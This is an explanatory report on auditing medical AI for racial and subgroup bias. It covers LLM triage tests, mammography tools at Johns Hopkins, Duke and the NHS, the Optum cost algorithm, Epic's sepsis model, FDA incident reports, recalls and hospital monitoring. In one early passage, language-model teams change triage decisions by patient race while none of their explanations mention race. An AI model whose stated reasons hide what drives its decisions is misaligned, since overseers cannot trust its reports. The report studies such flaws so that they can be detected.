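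This is the opposite of the underdiagnosis in chest X-ray audits. Wang and colleagues still regard it as harmful, because it diverts limited emergency care according to race instead of need. The models' triage was about equally accurate for the Black and white versions, so comparing accuracy would have missed the problem.

The paper also claims, on weak evidence, that every model has at least one team arrangement that amplifies the gap. The arrangement cannot affect answers given before the discussion starts, yet for the model Mistral the gap at that stage ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements. Chance variation could therefore explain most of the apparent amplification.

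Several obvious fixes failed. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing words about race from what it read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level. The triage numbers in the earlier answers already differed. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Removing race from the case before showing it to any copy did work, and accuracy changed little, although real notes may contain other clues to race. The researchers also gave each copy a version of the same patient with a different race. Letting every copy read all the others' answers reduced the difference between the copies that saw the Black and white versions by 67% to 94%.

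Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In another test with two models, the team's decision differed between racial versions in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. A developer could have found the difference before release by running the complete system twice on each case, changing only the word for the patient's race. An X-ray has no such word, so testing an imaging system for racial bias usually requires images from enough patients in each group.

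## Studies of AI tools in use in hospitals

A hospital that has bought an AI product can test it on its own patients, just as the X-ray audits tested research models on public images. The hospital also has the patients' later diagnoses, so researchers don't have to rely only on labels extracted from old reports. But they must wait for those diagnoses, and by then the tool may have been in use for years.

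### Mammograms after breast surgery or a biopsy

In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins academic hospital system in Baltimore began using Transpara, an FDA-cleared tool from ScreenPoint Medical that looks for cancer on screening mammograms. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 98. The company classifies scores up to 42 as low, 43 to 74 as intermediate, and 75 and above as elevated. The tool also marks up to two suspicious findings on each view of the breast. At Johns Hopkins, one radiologist reads each mammogram with this output available and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

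In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, published in October 2026, Emily Ambinder and colleagues reviewed 24,427 screens from August 2024 to February 2025, each of a different woman. They wanted to see how the tool performed on women who had had breast surgery or who had a biopsy clip, a small marker left where doctors took a sample. Scars can look like tumours, and clips are dense and can attract attention or hide the tissue around them. The team identified these women, who accounted for 21% of the screens, by searching the mammography reports for keywords. They counted any woman as healthy if she had no confirmed breast cancer within a year.

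| | No surgery or clip | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| Sensitivity, intermediate or elevated score | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Sensitivity, elevated score only | 49.4% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| False positive rate, intermediate or elevated score | 35.6% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| False positive rate, elevated score only | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
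| Positive predictive value, elevated score only | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

With intermediate scores counted as positive, the tool flagged at least 90% of the cancers in every group, and the paper concludes that sensitivity was preserved. The evidence for this is limited because the two smaller groups had only about 20 cancers each, a tenth of the number needed to detect a 10-point gap. For women with a clip, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the tool could be missing as many as three in ten of their cancers. The team also relied on the hospital's own records, which may omit cancers diagnosed elsewhere.

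Transpara may give a whole examination a high score after marking a scar instead of the cancer. It marked the cancer itself in 86.6% of cases among women without surgery or a clip, 81.0% after surgery and 80.0% with a clip. The differences were not statistically significant, but Ambinder and colleagues suggest that a real one could arise if scars and clips use up both of the marks allowed on a view, leaving none for a cancer.

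The evidence on false positives is much stronger because it comes from thousands of healthy women. At the elevated level, the false-positive rate more than doubled in both groups. The paper also shows examples from the intermediate level, where the tool marked a metal clip, a gel clip and a surgical scar that had not changed since earlier examinations.

### Why an elevated score meant less

Positive predictive value depends on the sensitivity s, the prevalence of the disease p and the false positive rate f:

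PPV = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The first term, s × p, is the share of all women who both have cancer and get an elevated score. The second, f × (1 − p), is the share who do not have cancer but get an elevated score. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 women from each group.

| Per 1,000 women screened | No surgery or clip | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have cancer | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
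| Have cancer and an elevated score | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Are healthy and have an elevated score | 26.7 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so the fall was mostly due to false alarms. If the women with earlier surgery had differed from the first group only in their false alarms, the value would have been 4.2 / (4.2 + 58.9), or 6.7%. The remaining drop to 5.5% comes from slightly lower sensitivity and prevalence, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

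ScreenPoint's guide lists the number of cancers to expect per 1,000 examinations at each level. A radiologist who relied on it would have expected many more.

| Score | Vendor's figure | No surgery or clip | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Elevated | 167 | 136 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

According to the guide, one in six women with an elevated score has cancer. At Johns Hopkins, the proportion was about one in seven among women without surgery or a clip, and one in twenty among the others. The shortfall in the first group is modest (95% confidence interval of 111 to 166 per 1,000 women with elevated scores), and a lower cancer rate at Johns Hopkins does not explain it. Given that group's mix of scores, the vendor's figures imply 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, but the radiologists found 8.0. More of the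 cancers had low or intermediate scores than the guide would suggest.

The company could have found the problem with false alarms before release. Detecting a rise from 2.7% to 6% takes only about 600 healthy women per group, and a fifth of the women at an ordinary screening service have had surgery or a clip. Ambinder and colleagues note that developers have mostly validated mammography tools on sets with extra cancers added, or on women with no surgery or clips. Most likely, nobody tested women with surgery or clips separately, though ScreenPoint may have unpublished results.

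The hospital could also have seen a warning much sooner than October 2026, because counting scores requires no follow-up. More than 6% of women who had surgery or a clip got an elevated score, compared with 3.1% of the rest, and the hospital screened more than 700 women from each of the two groups every two months.

### False alarms by race

Among women with earlier surgery, 63.9% of those with a false elevated score were white, compared with 70.7% of healthy women with lower scores. Among women with a clip, the figures were 52.6% and 65.1%. The paper's counts imply that about 6% of white women with a clip had a false elevated score, compared with about 10% of other women.

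This comparison did not adjust for other factors. The women with false alarms were also older, and they may have had more procedures or more visible scars. The counts also do not match, since the comparison by race includes 192 false elevated scores in the clip group and the main results include only 154. The team did not make the same comparison for the 79% of women without surgery or a clip, and did not measure sensitivity by race. Ambinder and colleagues suggest that developers trained such tools mostly on white patients, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish the cause.

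A study at Duke University gives better evidence about race, though it tested a different product and did not observe its use in patient care. Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran an FDA-cleared algorithm on mammograms from 2016 to 2019. The product was iCAD's ProFound AI 3.0, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast imaging AI algorithm influenced by patient characteristics*. The study included 4,855 women who had remained free of cancer for two years, so every positive result was a false alarm. The team sampled by race and ethnicity to get large groups, and included 1,316 white, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic women.

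The algorithm gave each mammogram a case score, for how likely it was to show cancer, and a risk score, for how likely the woman was to develop cancer within a year. The table gives the odds ratios for a false alarm.

| Group | Compared with | Case score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | White women | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Asian women | White women | 0.7 | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
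| Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | 1.1 (not significant) | 3.5 |
| Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | 1.9 | 7.9 |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 10% of white women had a false alarm, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean that 14.3% of Black women had one, and a ratio of 0.7 would mean that 7.2% of Asian women did. The odds for Hispanic and white women did not differ significantly. These estimates take account of race, age and breast density together, which the Johns Hopkins comparison did not. The odds of a false-positive risk score were also 2.8 times as high for women with extremely dense breasts as for women with fatty breasts.

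The large effects of age and density on the risk score are not necessarily a flaw, because breast cancer is more common in older women and in women with dense breasts. A good predictor should give these women higher scores, even though most of them will not develop cancer within a year. That argument doesn't apply to the case score, which concerns what is on the mammogram now. In one example from RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024), the algorithm gave a 59-year-old Black woman a case score of 96 because of calcium deposits in her blood vessels.

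Because none of the women had cancer, the study could not measure how many cancers the algorithm misses. In the chest X-ray audits, groups with more false alarms tended to have fewer missed cases. The algorithm's additional false alarms in Black women could likewise come with fewer missed cancers, or the algorithm could simply be less accurate for them. Finding out which is true would require testing it on mammograms of Black and white women who did have cancer.

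No radiologist saw these scores during care, and no woman had extra tests because of them. With this design, the developer could have done the same study before release, using archived images. In NCI's *Evaluating Diversity in an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model for Breast Cancer*, Nguyen said the developer has access to large and diverse collections of mammograms. The Duke team was working with the company to understand the differences.

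### Studies that found similar performance

In the largest reassuring study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system on archived mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. Several of the researchers work for Google. The system detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are far below the 90% at Johns Hopkins, mainly because the team counted every cancer found within 39 months. When the team counted only the cancers found at that screening, the system detected 91.3%.

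Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between the system and the first reader by age, ethnicity, breast density or neighbourhood deprivation, but some groups were too small for a firm answer. Among women of mixed ethnicity, for example, the system's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference.

The team also compared the software with humans within each group, so the difference between software and human could be zero even if both missed more cancers in Black women than in white women. The result therefore suggests that the system would not make existing inequalities much worse, but it does not show that the system is equally accurate for everyone. The team also noticed that the system somewhat overestimated the risk for Asian women, mostly at thresholds outside the range it used. In the Duke study,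 Asian women had fewer false alarms than white women, so one product's pattern may not hold for another.

A smaller American study, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity by age, race or breast density. It had only 202 patients, all of whom went on to have a biopsy, so it could have missed even a large difference between groups.

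The British project then tested the software in working clinics. At 12 screening sites in London, the system processed 9,266 new mammograms while human readers continued to make all the decisions. The team had used data from 2016 to set the system's threshold for flagging. After about two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After the team reset the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

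The system still ranked mammograms equally well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data, but its threshold no longer suited the images. The same problem arose in the simulation in which researchers set the threshold on one manufacturer's machines and applied it to another's. In the archived data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one, which hinted at the problem. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss study of 22,673 mammograms, also found large differences between three machines.

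A silent trial like the one in London can find this kind of fault before it affects anyone. Finding the fault there took two weeks because the team only had to count how many women the system flagged. Finding a gap in sensitivity would have taken far longer, since the whole trial included just 73 cancers.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Some of the strongest evidence of racial bias in a medical product already in use comes from outside imaging. Many American hospitals and insurers offer care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are limited, so they use algorithms to choose the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of these algorithms, used across the country, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They used data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients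 at an academic hospital.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

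A test of how well the algorithm predicted cost would have found little wrong. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Using predicted cost to measure need therefore understated how much care Black patients needed compared with white patients.

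The paper's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm would have in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the same data, and these are a better guide to what a developer could achieve by changing what the model predicts. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness.

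New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, to stop using it or produce evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The company replied that the study had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost. This was true but did not answer the objection. Other developers had also chosen to predict cost, and Obermeyer said in a 2023 interview, Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, that many of the algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias.

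A developer could have found this flaw before release by comparing the scores with patients' diagnoses as well as their costs. The comparison would not have needed many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a tool that could identify the less biased label from the records of 1,024 people, 3% of those available.

### The Epic sepsis model

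Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

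Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 12% of those involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

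Much of that gap came from how Epic labelled sepsis cases. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict the cases that doctors have recognised, at about the time they recognise them. The Michigan study defined sepsis by clinical criteria and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong under its own definition of sepsis, but considered that definition of little use to hospitals. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

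Elsewhere, reported AUCs for the first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital could have tested the model on its own patients by first running it with the alerts off.

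Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own results, and it beat the first version at every site. False alarms were still common, and at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

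Wong and colleagues also checked for unequal performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. Their data included 1,824 Black patients with sepsis, many more cases than any of the mammography studies had. However, they compared AUCs and typical scores, not sensitivity by race at the threshold a hospital would use. Even when AUCs are similar, a tool can miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another.

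In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study published the flaw, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version and 95 used the new one.

### When a clinician makes the final decision

UnitedHealth defended its algorithm partly by saying that doctors made the decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much difference that made. Of the patients the hospital enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses would have given 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, perhaps because the scores had already determined which patients they considered.

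Radiologists can more easily correct a mammography tool's errors because they examine every image themselves. At Johns Hopkins, Transpara rated the examinations containing 17 of the 205 cancers as low risk, but radiologists still found nine of those 17.

Radiologists can also overrule the tool when it is right. They missed 18 cancers that were found within a year, and Transpara had marked the correct spot in three of them. All three had intermediate scores, as did about a third of healthy women, so a radiologist could easily have dismissed the mark. In earlier studies that ran AI on old mammograms, it marked about 30% of the cancers that readers had missed. Ambinder and colleagues point out that such studies may overstate the benefit because they assume that a radiologist would have acted on the mark.

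*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, points out that clinicians can correct individual errors without noticing a pattern because they see alerts one patient at a time. A radiologist at Johns Hopkins might dismiss a marked clip several times a week without learning that an elevated score means cancer in one out of twenty such women.

The Johns Hopkins paper does not report how many women in each group the radiologists recalled, so it cannot show whether the extra false alarms led to extra tests. An earlier study by the same team found no significant change in the overall recall rate after the hospital adopted Transpara. But women with surgery or a clip make up only a fifth of those screened, so their recall rate could have risen without significantly changing the overall rate. The hospital could check by comparing these women's recall rates before and after March 2024.

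## Incident reports, recalls and monitoring

The Johns Hopkins team found the extra false alarms around scars and biopsy clips because it looked for them. When nobody runs such a study, flaws have to be found another way. One of the FDA's main tools for monitoring devices already on sale is a collection of reports on individual incidents, which the agency originally built for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

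### How a problem reaches the FDA

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the FDA's reporting rules for medical devices. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Importers and health facilities also have reporting duties, and doctors can report voluntarily. The manufacturer usually has 30 days to report, or five if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database.

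Suppose X-ray software fails to flag a lung tumour and the radiologist also misses it. Before anyone can file a report, another doctor has to diagnose the tumour, perhaps a year later and at a different hospital. Someone then has to check what the software did with the old X-ray and decide that it missed the tumour because of a fault, not just because the case was hard. The manufacturer must also agree that the event fits the definition of a reportable event.

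Some problems never lead to an incident. Babic and colleagues give the example of doctors who find a triage tool useless and start ignoring it. They have no particular reason to tell the manufacturer, and uselessness isn't normally reportable.

### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues searched for incident reports on 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. The two products with the most reports do not read medical images. One identifies bacteria in laboratory samples and had 319 reports, mostly about misidentified microbes. The other, a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, had 275.

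According to the paper, fewer than five AI devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure can't be right if the paper's table is correct. The four product categories with the most reports account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more than that. The reports are still very concentrated, and most AI devices have none.

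The number of reports about a product doesn't show how dangerous it is. MAUDE does not record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count, and a diligent manufacturer may report more. Many of the glucose meter's reports described mistakes by users, such as one who had used expired test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

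The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The location of an incident matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different patients or scanners. If reports omit the location, an investigator can't tell whether ten similar reports came from ten hospitals or from one with an unusual scanner.

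Of the 943 reports, the FDA classed 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, and neither report attributed the death to the device. One of the injury reports concerned a patient with serious chest pain whose heart scan analysis had wrongly come back negative. The manufacturer traced that error to a human analyst, not the software. Even the injury and death categories are therefore a poor guide to what the AI got wrong.

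### Why bias produces no report

The X-ray software in the earlier invented example has an overall sensitivity of 92.5% but misses 30% of the sick patients in Group B. Each of those misses looks like part of the expected 7.5% overall miss rate. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended, and a single miss doesn't show one, because software that performs as advertised also misses some patients.

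The software missed 45 of the 900 sick patients in Group A (5%) and 30 of the 100 in Group B (30%). Even if staff discovered and reported every miss, which is very optimistic, anyone who counted the reports would conclude that Group A had the bigger problem. Incident reports don't contain the number of sick patients in each group, so they aren't enough to calculate the miss rates.

Babic and colleagues make a similar point about calibration. If the software gives 100 patients an 80% chance of disease each and only 30 have it, the software is badly calibrated. A report about any one of those patients wouldn't show this, because even well-calibrated software can give an 80% chance to a patient who turns out to be healthy.

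Bias in false alarms is even less likely to produce a report. A radiologist who dismisses a mark on a biopsy clip loses a few seconds, and the patient is unharmed. If the radiologist recalls the patient, she has an unnecessary test, which is unpleasant but rarely causes serious injury.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers update the FDA every three months on changes in the training data or the conditions of use. Manufacturers would also have to check whether their software treats similar patients alike. The paper's example is a skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so calls harmless moles malignant more often on pale patients. Comparing pairs of otherwise similar patients could expose this error. Babic and colleagues also support labels that list the groups a product was tested on, so that a hospital treating young Black women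 would know if the test patients were all middle-aged white men.

In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association (AHA) proposed a smaller change, a new field in the incident report for differences between the training data and the patients a device serves. That would help only if the person filing the report knew about the difference. Quarterly updates are more promising for bias because they could compare whole groups of patients, but this would require diagnoses, which hospitals have but manufacturers often lack.

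### Two studies of recalls

A recall is a correction or withdrawal of a device already sold, so it at least shows that somebody found a problem and acted on it. Two studies examined whether devices with little published testing are recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a clear link, while *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker one.

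| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Time from authorisation to recall | 43% of recall events within a year | Median of 458 days |
| Devices compared | No reported validation, against some | Study information missing, against a reported study |
| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

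A hazard ratio of 1.39 means that, at any given time, devices not yet recalled are recalled at a rate 39% higher than in the comparison group. Recalls are rare enough here that odds ratios and hazard ratios should be similar, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference.

In the data from Ren and colleagues, manufacturers recalled 13 of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study (2.6%), 17 of the 218 without one (7.8%) and 13 of the 180 with no information either way (7.2%). For the last two groups combined, the raw odds of a recall are about 3.1 times as high as for devices with a study, close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues reported.

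The two studies' results differ more once the researchers adjust for other factors. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether the product was standalone software or software built into a machine. Manufacturers recalled 2.1% of the standalone software and 12.1% of the machines. A scanner can have a loose part or an electrical fault, and its maker may have had no reason to run a clinical study of the software inside. If so, hardware faults would produce a link between missing studies and recalls even if no algorithm failed. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for whether the software was built into a machine.

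Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted too much. Their model controls for the problems reported with each device. If poor testing lets problems through and those problems lead to a recall, controlling for them removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. The model also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect, a sensible precaution with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices. Its interval includes both 1, which would mean no link, and 2.8.

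The two results are therefore compatible. Devices without published studies are recalled more often, but nobody has yet shown how much of that comes from the missing tests. Ren and colleagues overstate their result when they describe missing study information as one of the most significant factors. They counted a factor as raising the risk if the probability that it did so was 80% in their model, while the conventional standard corresponds to about 97.5%.

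The finding that 43% of recall events came within a year partly reflects how new the devices are, because a product cleared 18 months before the study could not have had a recall in its third year. Lee and colleagues allowed for this by also calculating the share of devices still free of recalls at each age: 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices thus had their first recall in the first year, and roughly half that share in each of the next two, so recalls do come early, but the pattern is weaker than the 43% suggests.

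### What recalls reveal about the AI

Lee and colleagues sorted 182 recall events by the cause the manufacturer gave. Errors of diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109, and delays or loss of function for 44. Another 27 were physical or biochemical hazards, which are unlikely to involve an algorithm. Measurement errors can also come from a sensor or a chemical rather than the AI.

Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. The paper suggests that investors may push these companies to launch products too soon. Public companies also accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units, so a simpler explanation is that their products have more users to notice faults. Many of their products may also be machines with more parts that can fail.

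Ren and colleagues examined the problems reported in MAUDE and in the safety notices that manufacturers issue in 18 European countries. Problems with how people used the device were the most common among the 43 recalled products, affecting 12. The data can't show what triggered the recalls, although Ren and colleagues write that these problems were the most frequent trigger. The analysis did not require a report to come before the recall, and some European notices may have announced the same corrective action that the FDA recorded as a recall.

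The team found no matching report in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. It matched reports by product and manufacturer name, so it probably missed some. But manufacturers also seem to learn about many faults in other ways, such as through their own checks, and a regulator who relied on incident reports would have had no warning of these recalls.

Neither study had a category for unequal performance between groups of patients, so neither shows how many recalls were due to bias. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. A company that found its software was missing more cancers in Black women, and fixed it in a routine update, might not appear in these figures.

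### What a hospital can monitor

Bias becomes visible only across many patients, so somebody has to collect data on all of them, including those for whom nothing went wrong. A hospital can do this at three points.

| What to track in each group | Example | When the data arrive | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, race, scanner model | At once | The patients or machines differ from those in the test |
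| Outputs | Share of patients flagged | At once | The threshold no longer fits |
| Outcomes | Share of cancers flagged | Months or years later | The software misses more cases |

Outputs are the easiest to watch. Suppose the software normally flags 10% of patients in a group, and the hospital sees 500 of them a week. The weekly share will vary by chance, and a common rule is to investigate only if it leaves this range:

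p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 500, the range is about 6% to 14%. If a new scanner pushed the true share up to 15%, the hospital would have about a 73% chance of noticing in the first week and 93% by the end of the second. Each group would produce a false alarm about once every seven years, so a hospital watching 20 groups would get one about every four months. With only 50 patients a week, the upper limit would be nearly 23%, and the same fault could go unnoticed for a long time unless the hospital combined several weeks of data.

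This method works well for detecting a threshold that suits one machine but not another. In the London trial of Google's mammography system, counting flags for about two weeks was enough to show that the old threshold was no longer suitable.

Comparing how often the software flags patients in each group is a poor way to detect missed cancers. In a hypothetical screening programme, 8 in 1,000 people have cancer and the software has a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If its sensitivity is 95% in Group A and 70% in Group B, it flags 10.7% of Group A and 10.5% of Group B. The hospital would need about 370,000 patients from each group to detect that difference reliably. If it knew which patients had cancer, it could detect the gap in sensitivity with about 32 cancers per group, or about 4,000 patients per group.

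One exception is a fault that generally lowers a group's scores, because it also lowers the share of patients flagged in that group. In the chest X-ray audits, groups with more missed cases often had fewer false alarms for this reason. An unusually low share of flagged patients in one group is therefore worth investigating, although it could also mean that fewer people in the group are sick.

### Waiting for the outcomes

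A hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has sepsis. For breast cancer, the Johns Hopkins team waited a year after each screen, which still leaves out cancers that surface later. Early results can therefore be much too favourable, as the Swedish mammography simulation showed.

The software also influences which cancers the hospital finds. Doctors do more tests on patients it flags, so those patients' cancers enter the records, while cancers in unflagged patients may stay hidden. Sensitivity calculated from those records will then look too high, and the error will be largest in the group with the most missed cases. A hospital can correct for this by having experts reread a random sample of unflagged images, but this is slow because missed cancers are rare. In the screening example, 1,000 unflagged images would contain about three missed cancers if they came from Group B, and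 usually none or one if they came from Group A.

Detecting a 10-point gap when Group B makes up a tenth of the women requires 167,000 mammograms. A large hospital system that does 40,000 a year would need over four years to reach that number, plus at least a year of follow-up for the last women screened. Twenty such systems pooling their results would have enough mammograms in 11 weeks, but they would still have to wait for the diagnoses. They would also need to record race the same way and run the same version of the software.

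Pooling data from several hospitals can hide a fault that exists at only one of them. The practical answer is probably for each hospital to monitor its own inputs and outputs and for a shared registry to compare outcomes between groups.

### Who should do it

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that large academic hospitals scrutinise AI tools closely. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but said that in her experience "that's not always happening". In its letter, the AHA warns that some hospitals, particularly rural ones and those serving poorer patients, may not have the staff to monitor AI, and says that many of them have not deployed it for that reason. Where such hospitals do use AI, flaws affecting their patients may be the last to be found.

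In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity. The article provides a checklist for auditing a product before buying it, sample contract clauses and a lighter approach for small hospitals. Contracts are useful here because a buyer can require results broken down by race, which the FDA only recommends.

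On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. The request covered performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and the changes that should trigger a new assessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive reports that the main groups disagreed over who should do the monitoring.

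Hospitals and surgeons said manufacturers should monitor AI systems after release. The American Hospital Association (AHA) pointed out that many of these systems are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws, and asked for standards requiring vendors to measure performance and tell users the results. It also wanted to exempt administrative software and clinical decision support tools, which could leave some important systems unmonitored. For example, a monitoring rule limited to diagnosis and treatment might not have covered the cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

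Manufacturers opposed a general monitoring requirement. AdvaMed, a trade group, said existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and warned against duplicating them. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models, which do not change by themselves after release, may not need monitoring.

The argument about locked models is weak, because distribution shift can affect a model that never changes, as it did in London. AdvaMed's argument that one method won't suit every device is stronger. Software that measures the length of a bone doesn't need the same surveillance as software that decides which mammograms look suspicious.

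Patients asked for measures that incident reports leave out. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, listed extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan had changed. Most of the harm from a higher false alarm rate in one group of patients would take forms like these.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces new content, such as the text of a radiology report, instead of a score. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by September 2026 but no generative ones. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative devices.

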